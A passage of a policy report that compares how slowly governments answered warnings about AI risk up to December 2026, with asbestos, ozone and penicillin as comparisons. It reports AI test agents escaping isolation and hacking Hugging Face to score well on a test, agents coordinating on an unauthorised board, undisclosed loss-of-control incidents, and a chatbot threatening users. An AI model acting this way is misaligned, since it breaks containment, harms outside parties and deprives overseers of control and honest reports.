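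The cryptographers of 2006 had prepared for quantum computers, but their work turned out to help against AI as well, because the remedy for both was to replace the old mathematics with something different. Reviewers had also tested the new methods against ordinary computers, which AI models run on. If the companies had found these weaknesses in 2015, no approved replacement would have existed, and NIST needed almost eight years to produce one. In 2026, two companies could plan to finish their own switch in about seven months. The IAEA's guidelines had helped in a similar way after Chernobyl, but the encryption standards helped against a threat their designers had not had in mind.

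This was partly luck, because the weaknesses could have been in the new standards instead. On November 30 Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's first three standards. The company said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concluded that readiness now depended more on being able to change encryption methods easily than on trusting any one of them. An organisation that builds its systems to allow such changes has to find and replace its old encryption only once, and can make later changes much faster.

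The December statements were mostly advice, so the wait for a main measure continues. Soghoian says NIST plans to bring forward the dates on which it stops approving the older methods. He compares the rush to the work on the year 2000 computer bug, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that hurried changes can knock important systems offline. Leaving so much of the switch until now has made that more likely. A company that began when the standards appeared in 2024 has had two years to find its old encryption and test the replacements, while one that begins in 2027 may have to do both at once. Even a flawless switch would not protect messages that adversaries have already copied.

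## Artificial intelligence, warnings and responses up to December 2026

The first warnings about AI were older and much vaguer than Shor's warning about encryption. In a BBC talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing said machines might come to think better than people do, a danger he called "remote but not astronomically remote". In a lecture at about the same time, he said people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Governments did almost nothing about this danger for more than seventy years, until several of them acted within months of each other in 2023.

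### The warnings

Turing said little about how machines would take control and called for no action, so his remarks are closer to a forecast than to an early warning. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control in machines and animals, described a mechanism in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that a machine could act so fast that its operators would notice a mistake only when it was too late to stop it. They would therefore have to be "quite sure" that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

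Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how machines might get far ahead of people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the article began by saying that human survival depended on building this machine early. In the 1990s Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

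Under our rule, we would count from the earliest qualifying warning, which is Wiener's. For the long count we start from Good's instead, because many people who warn about loss of control have in mind the machine he described. Starting from Wiener would add five years to every figure below, and starting from Turing would add fourteen.

Few people took up the subject until Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought it to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. Elon Musk gave $10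 million for the research, but private money doesn't count as a measure in this report.

The two best-known statements came in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the same charity asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

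In September 2025, scientists and former heads of state called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not done so. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public supported developing it. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the end of that month, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

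### Sixty years, eleven or two

The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Of the binding laws still in force, they were the first aimed at severe risks from the most capable models. How long this response took depends almost entirely on which warning it is measured from.

| Warning | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
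|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | 58 years | 1 year | 1 year | 60 years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 9 years | 1 year | 1 year | 11 years |
| The statements of 2023 | Less than a year | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

We date European recognition from September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The totals include the year between the Act's adoption and the date its duties applied, so the response lags comparable with those in the earlier cases are 59, 10 and 1 years.

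The sixty-year figure makes governments look slower than they were, because nobody in 1965 could have said which machines a law should cover, and for most of the time since then there was nothing to regulate. In that respect Good's article resembles Szilard's patent, which predated the discovery of fission. The two-year figure, however, makes governments look too fast. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to control uses of AI such as screening job applicants, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Without a bill already under negotiation, they could hardly have passed such a law within a year of the 2023 statements. It is also unclear whether they were responding to the warnings or to ChatGPT itself.

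### Europe's duties and postponements

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations have the strictest duties. They must notify the Commission and ensure that the models are safe and secure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone. Since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission, it has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and have models withdrawn or recalled. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began.

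The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring and credit decisions, were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The Act took about three years to adopt. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law was published eight months later, on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

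The same amending law also shows how quickly the EU can add a rule. A scandal broke out in early 2026 because people had used Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to make fake nude pictures of real people. Legislators added a ban on systems that make such pictures to the bill they were already negotiating, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

### China, the United States and the safety institutes

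China published binding rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. Companies that offer such a service to the public must keep forbidden political content out of it, and many must pass a security assessment. The rules mostly concern the content these services produce. They address warnings about loss of control only indirectly, because a government that already reviews AI services could later review them for other dangers.

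In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of its safety tests. This was the first binding American rule aimed at the most dangerous models. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, in January 2025, on his first day back in office. If we measured only the time to adoption, the American response would look fast and the repeal would be left out.

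Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced institutes to test these models, and Japan, Canada and others later did the same. The institutes have examined many models before release, but they need the companies' consent to do so and can't block a release. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one removed the word.

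### California and New York

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and they could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and the model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, arguing that a law based on model size could miss smaller models that were equally dangerous.

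Newsom then asked three experts to study the matter. Their working group's report (Bommasani et al.) took no position on any bill, but recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law is weaker than the vetoed bill, but companies were more willing to accept it.

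New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident but does not apply until January 2027. Meanwhile, federal officials and lawmakers have tried to limit state AI laws. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal would suspend some state AI laws for three years.

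### Public money

Governments funded AI safety before they passed laws on it. In April 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for a task force on advanced AI. The task force was originally meant partly to help the country adopt the technology, but within a few months it was working mainly on safety, and it later became the British institute. If this counts as the first public money aimed at the danger, it came 58 years after Good's article, nine years after Bostrom's book, and between the two statements of 2023.

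Other budgets were smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost at least ten times that much to train. Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. In 2025 Britain and its partners started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

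These sums can pay for testing and some research, so they count as a first measure, but they are far from a main measure. Public spending on AI safety grew far less in its first three years than the American uranium budget did between 1940 and 1942.

### Counting from capabilities instead of warnings

A study posted on an online forum in 2026 measured a different lag, which begins when a new AI capability appears, whether or not anyone has warned about it. The study covers six milestones between 2017 and the end of 2025, including advances in chatbots, self-driving cars and protein structure prediction. For each one, it looks for two later dates in China, the EU, Britain and the United States: the first official recognition of the capability and the first binding rule.

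The study measures recognition lag from the date a capability appears, so the lag can be negative. The Commission's 2021 proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT, so by the study's method the EU recognised ChatGPT's capability 19 months early. This is generous to the EU, because the proposal did not mention general-purpose models. The study found that governments usually recognised a capability quickly and then took much longer to pass a binding rule.

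The study also lists how many days several governments took to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022.

| Government | Days after ChatGPT | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 120 | The privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
| China | 258 | The rules on generative AI took effect |
| United States | 334 | President Biden signed his order |
| European Union | 373 | Negotiators agreed on the AI Act |

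Italy was fastest because its regulator, concerned about personal data and children, used an existing privacy law. ChatGPT returned to Italy within a month, after OpenAI made some changes. The other three figures stop at different stages. China's runs until its rules applied, but the EU's runs only until a political deal. China took 225 days to adopt its rules and 258 days to start applying them, while the EU took 538 and 976. The study's table therefore makes the EU look much closer to China than it was. The study also puts China's draft rules at about 170 days after ChatGPT's release, but the Chinese regulator published them on April 11, 2023, after 132 days.

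Many of the capabilities had no binding rule by the end of 2025, so their lags are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. A median can still be calculated when some lags are censored. Suppose three of five capabilities got rules after 6, 10 and 14 months, and the other two are still waiting after 20 and 40. The median is 14 months, however long the last two take. But if only the first two had rules and the other three had been waiting for at least 20 months, the median would be known only to be 20 months or more. The study therefore has no median for Britain or the United States.

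For China, the study gives a median time from capability to binding rule of 10.2 months in one passage and 31 months in another. The larger number comes from an analysis that "collapsed" the milestones, which probably means that it merged related ones. That could make a large difference, because China answered both ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the same rules, which produce two short lags, of 8.5 and 5 months, when the milestones are counted separately. The study also gives two figures for the EU, between 32.1 and 62.2 months in one passage and at least 62 months in another. Because there are only six milestones, a small change in method can move a median by years.

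China had the shortest lag on every milestone it had reached, and this ranking is more reliable than the medians. It regulated self-driving cars after about nine and a half months, while the United States took two years. None of the four governments had a binding rule for biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, a 2020 system that predicts protein shapes.

The study can't settle whether governments are getting faster, because one law can cover several older capabilities at once, and the newest of them then appears to have had the quickest response. Its medians also can't be compared with the lags for asbestos or ozone, which are measured from warnings. The same European duties came 32 months after ChatGPT, which is how long a new kind of product went without rules, but by then Good's prediction had gone 60 years without a response.

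### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later attacked HAWK, to the general public, because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. On June 9, about two months after deciding to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

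By then the American government had changed course. According to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), President Trump signed an order on June 2 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, attributes the change to the arrival of new frontier models. If Mythos was the main cause, the response took about two months and came before any known disaster.

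But the order is voluntary for the companies. It forbids officials to turn the reviews into a compulsory licence (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to.

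### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked another company. OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models' agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They used stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

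About 700 agents took part in the attack, over roughly two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator, found that some 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. Hugging Face and METR both thought the agents had attacked a real company to do well on a test. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers, while METR thought they were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

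The damage was small. The agents reached five customers' datasets, and OpenAI lost control of parts of its own research systems. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and it fits the definition used here. Wiener had worried that people would give a machine a purpose slightly different from the one they wanted and then be too slow to interfere, and few events before 2026 had matched that worry so closely.

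As with Chernobyl, this report starts a separate count of response time at the break-in. The EU was well placed to respond, because its enforcement powers began twelve days after the announcement. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the EU could even recall models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never publicly mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents until then.

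Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The inquiry may fail because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the EU's main law on dangerous models does not cover the stage at which the most serious known loss of control took place.

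### California's lawsuit

A coalition of American states' attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California announced an investigation in September, ordered the company to supply evidence on September 30, and sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Italy had taken 120 days to act against ChatGPT. Both governments relied on general laws already in force.

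Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, claiming that the company had hidden ChatGPT's dangers, especially to children, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). California's suit is instead about loss of control. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would break a law on unfair competition, and that the way the company develops models is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

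According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but it had disclosed only 27 to the public. The difference matters for dating warnings because the undisclosed incidents are like the private company memo in the invented solvent case. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

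California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. The fines would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations, so the order to change its practices matters more. The case will test Dickinson's view that courts can handle new technologies with old laws. That approach suits this case better than it suited cigarettes or spray cans, because everyone knows whose agents broke in. But the lawsuit doesn't count as a measure, and it could take years.

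### Congress and Britain

In the first week of December 2026, as the encryption weaknesses became public, members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards.
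- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the House had proposed suspending such laws only six months earlier. The break-in probably contributed to this change. Still, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, and only one Republican had backed it.

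The White House may act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe Schiff's licensing plan as a formal version of what the administration already does, which suggests that the "voluntary" reviews have become hard to refuse. The June order ruled out compulsory licences but not all other requirements. If the White House can legally enforce the deadline, the audit requirement would be the first binding federal rule on frontier developers since the repeal of Biden's order.

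Britain recognised the danger early but still has no law on frontier AI. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of AI that does not share human aims. Britain later hosted the first AI safety summit and funded the first AI safety institute. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that people must keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use that year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that he wants international principles to come before a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. This could delay the law for a long time, because Parliament would be waiting for other governments to agree before passing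 a law it could pass alone.

| Step | Date | Binding on companies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI | 2023 | Yes |
| Biden's order | 2023 | No, Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | Yes, with penalties since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | 2024 | No, the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | From January 2027 |
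| Trump's order on reviews before release | June 2026 | No |
| California's lawsuit | November 2026 | Only if a court rules against OpenAI |
| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | No, a proposal |
| Three bills in Congress | December 2026 | No |

All the binding rules in the table date from before the break-in. The Chernobyl treaties took five months, and four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement no legislature had adopted a new law in response to it. The rules in force mostly require developers to assess their models, publish their plans and report what goes wrong. The EU can also order a model off its market, but no binding rule anywhere limits how capable a company's models may be or clearly governs how the company must contain them during testing. The main measure has therefore not yet been adopted, and the lag is at least 61 years from Good's article, 12 from Bostrom's book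 and 3 from the statements of 2023.

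## Which features sped or slowed recognition, and which AI shares

Governments took three years to respond to the warning about recombinant DNA and 33 to respond to the first warning about asbestos. If features of the hazards explain the difference, the cases most like AI are a better guide to how long the response to AI will take than an average of all seven. The table lists eight features that might matter, as they stood between each warning and the first measure, with the fastest response on the left.

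| | DNA | Ozone | Atomic bomb | Tobacco | Climate | Encryption | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to recognition | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4–7 | 9 | 21 | 32 |
| Years to first measure | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 18 | 28 | 33 |
| Long latency | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Visible victims | No | No | No | Yes | Few | No | Yes |
| Experts mostly agreed within five years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
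| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Ready substitute | Yes | Yes | None needed | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Acting benefits the state | Slightly | Slightly | Greatly | No | No | Greatly | Slightly |
| Official body with power to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Harm crosses borders | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Producers" here means everyone who would have to change what they do, which for encryption includes almost every organisation with a computer. Only money and power count as benefits to the state. Tobacco scores "no" because governments taxed cigarettes.

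In all three fast cases, only a few people or companies had to change course, and an official body could already act. These two features fit the lags best, but each has one clear exception. A few companies dominated the cigarette market too, which made it easier for them to organise a joint campaign against the evidence. Britain had factory inspectors before anyone warned about asbestos, but they still took 32 years to establish that the dust was dangerous.

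The availability of substitutes also fits the differences in speed fairly well. Biologists could use weakened bacteria and manufacturers could put other gases in spray cans, so both groups kept most of what they wanted, while smokers had no comparable substitute. But substitutes were partly a result of regulation, as in the ozone case, so a fast response may be possible even if none exist at the time of a warning.

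Governments did not act faster when a hazard had visible victims. The three fastest responses came before the danger had hurt anyone, while asbestos and tobacco already had victims when the warnings came. The victims themselves probably don't slow governments down, but a product with visible victims usually also has factories, customers and owners who will defend it. Cross-border harm and benefits to the state don't explain the lags either. The American government had a strong security interest in both the bomb and quantum-safe encryption, yet it took 5 years to act on the warning about the bomb and 28 years to act on the one about encryption.

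We can conclude very little about eight features from seven cases. Suppose a feature has no influence and is present in four of the seven cases. Of the 35 ways to choose four cases from seven, 4 include all three fast ones, so an irrelevant feature would fit as well as the two best features do about 11% of the time. With eight such features, the chance that at least one would fit this well is about 62%. We also chose the features after reading the histories, and some entries, such as the one for asbestos producers, could reasonably be different. The recombinant DNA and ozone cases also match on most rows, so we can't tell from them which of their shared features mattered.

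### The search for people who acted early

AI Impacts looked for more cases in its 2020 survey, but its interest was in people who prepared early for a danger, not in how long governments took to respond. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, examined 20 leads, scored each from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and took a weighted average. A high score meant the case resembled work on AI risk as he saw it then.

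| Criterion | Weight | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | Acting decades before the danger arrived |
| Feedback | 10 | Few chances to learn from mistakes |
| Complex prediction | 5 | A solution that depended on a complicated forecast |
| Novelty | 3 | A danger unlike earlier ones |
| Scientific concern | 2 | Little concern among other scientists |
| Specificity | 2 | Work with few other uses |
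| Severity | 2 | A serious danger to the whole world |

None of the new cases scored higher than Szilard's 7.24, which Korzekwa used for comparison. Antibiotic resistance was closest at 7.11. The Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14, preparations for the year 2000 computer bug 5.76, and Asilomar 5.70. The "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, scored lowest at 3.22. Korzekwa found no clear example of people solving a severe, complex problem decades ahead without help from feedback, similar experience or wider scientific concern, though he thought six cases deserved more research.

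The scores for feedback averaged only 3.8, and none was above 7. Even people preparing for rare events had usually been able to learn something as they went. Swiss planners watched other countries' wars while they built mountain defences. Korzekwa saw two ways to read this result. Either feedback is common, and people working on AI should expect some too, or AI is unusual because the first serious failure to control a very capable system might be the last. The incidents of 2026 support the first reading for current AI systems. They can't show which reading holds for much more capable systems, which might behave differently once they could escape control.

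The scores are very rough. Korzekwa did little research on each case, and his high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones. For more than half of the cases, the high estimate was above Szilard's score. The leads came from internet searches, friends and people hoping for a reward, so they are not a fair sample of past warnings. Years in advance also made up almost half of the total weight, so a score depends heavily on the date when a danger is said to have begun, as the antibiotic case shows.

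### Fleming's warning about penicillin

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned at the end of his 1945 Nobel lecture that people might one day buy the drug in shops and take too little of it. A weak dose kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the hardier ones to multiply, so the drug gradually stops working for everyone.

The 2020 survey dated this warning more than twenty years before the first documented resistant bacteria. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), a later study for the same organisation, found that doctors had seen resistant infections in 1942, during the first clinical trials. The survey's formula gave 9.6 points for acting twenty years ahead and 2.75 for acting with no lead time. If Korzekwa gave Fleming the full twenty years, changing that to none would cut the score from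 7.11 to about 4.0. Stewart still thinks twenty years is a fair figure, because resistance became widespread outside hospitals only in the late 1960s, when the discovery of new antibiotics was also slowing.

To warn about resistance, Fleming had to foresee that penicillin would become plentiful, that someone would invent an oral form, and that patients would misuse it. None of these was very hard to predict for someone who followed the field, but others got them wrong. In 1944 one doctor argued that resistance was less of a danger with penicillin than with older drugs because patients couldn't easily give it to themselves. A commercial oral form appeared in 1951.

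Britain responded quickly, restricting penicillin sales in 1947, two years after Fleming's lecture and five years after the first reports of resistance. That year the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, told Parliament that the experts he had consulted, including Fleming, were unanimous about the danger. One member called the bill "a pretty tall order", since penicillin was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug, but Parliament passed it. By 1953 the United States also required a prescription for antibiotics, partly because of resistance.

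Penicillin was not one of the seven cases, so it is a small independent test of the pattern in the table. It fits reasonably well, since Parliament could act directly and the law let patients keep using the drug and companies keep selling it. The test is weak, though, because a search for people who acted early will tend to find quick responses.

The early success didn't last. In 1949 researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics made farm animals grow faster, and the United States licensed medicated feed in 1951. British farmers wanted it too, and in 1953 Parliament amended the law to allow it. One member asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". In 1969 a government committee under Michael Swann recommended restricting antibiotics in feed and wrote that "the cry for more research should not be allowed to hold up" its recommendations. Britain then partly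 banned antibiotics in feed. According to *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, later officials weakened the committee's conclusions, and researchers didn't properly follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

Drug-resistant infections now contribute to more than 35,000 American deaths a year. The British Parliament understood the danger in 1947, but in 1953 it made an exception to its restrictions on penicillin once the drug had a profitable new use. AI rules face the same pressure, and early ones don't always last either. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the EU has postponed some of its AI rules.

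Stewart points out, however, that researchers in the 1940s could breed resistant bacteria in a dish, while nobody can yet study an AI system far more capable than people. Partly for this reason, experts agreed much more about penicillin than they do about AI.

### Where AI points both ways

AI shares one of the two best-fitting features with the fast cases, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. This should make them easier to regulate, as it did with CFC makers, but it also helps them organise, as the tobacco companies did. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes a very small group of companies, executives and investors spending heavily to influence AI regulation.

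Unlike CFCs, AI also has great commercial and military value. The American military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, has an estimated 80,000 users. The bomb's military value sped up the response because the response was to build one. A government that takes warnings about AI seriously may likewise decide that it must get the most capable systems before its rivals do. It would then be quick to fund AI and slow to restrict it, as happened with the bomb.

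The other features are mixed too:

- **Official body.** Europe has one, but the American and British institutes depend on the companies' consent, and no American federal agency has clear power to block a release.
- **Substitutes.** Developers can replace some risky practices with safer ones, such as better isolation during tests, just as biologists adopted containment. But there is no safer product that does everything a highly capable model does, because the same abilities make it useful and dangerous.
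- **Expert agreement.** In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, 18% called the problem of aligning AI either not real or not important. Many prominent researchers have since signed warnings about extinction, but experts still disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen.
- **Latency and victims.** Harm can appear very fast, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. So far, though, AI systems acting outside their developers' control have done little damage. The public record is also incomplete, because by California's account OpenAI had not disclosed most of its incidents.
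- **Borders.** Companies sell the same models around the world, and an attack can begin in one country and do its damage in another. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, but climate change shows that a shared danger doesn't produce a cheap agreement.

AI has few producers, like the fast cases, but lacks a full substitute, like the slow ones. A government could fairly easily require tests and reports from a few companies, but it would find it much harder to limit capabilities that its companies and armed forces want.

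### Lobbying and elections

AI companies are spending more on political influence as governments consider rules. *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned a record of about $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet $5.3 million and Anthropic $1.97 million. These sums cover all of each company's lobbying, which for Meta and Alphabet includes many subjects besides AI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta still spent more than the other large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

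The growth in AI companies' lobbying spending is more informative than the totals. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. By then, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them meant to reduce harm.

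Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, exaggerated when he told the same investigators that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some companies want more oversight, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. In this respect the AI industry differs from tobacco, whose leading companies jointly denied the danger. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, though a company can accept that a danger exists and still fight every specific rule against it.

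Spending on elections is much larger. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their backers gave before the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

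This money may have bought less than its donors hoped. A week before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing their tactics after criticism from both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed then lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet. Candidates lose for many reasons, so the results don't prove that voters wanted stricter AI rules. But they suggest that opposing such rules is not yet a safe way to win, and they make it less likely that the AI industry can hold off regulation for decades with money alone, as tobacco companies did.

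### How much evidence should come first?

Opponents of early rules can argue that nobody knows enough about the danger, which is a more respectable argument than protecting profits. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) are "not meaningful". They pointed out that there is no past data to check such predictions against, and objected to basing policy on speculative estimates.

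*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both passages to argue against them. Casper and his colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but think demanding too much of it before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company corrected the behaviour but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the failure. A good record can also be misleading. NASA's shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

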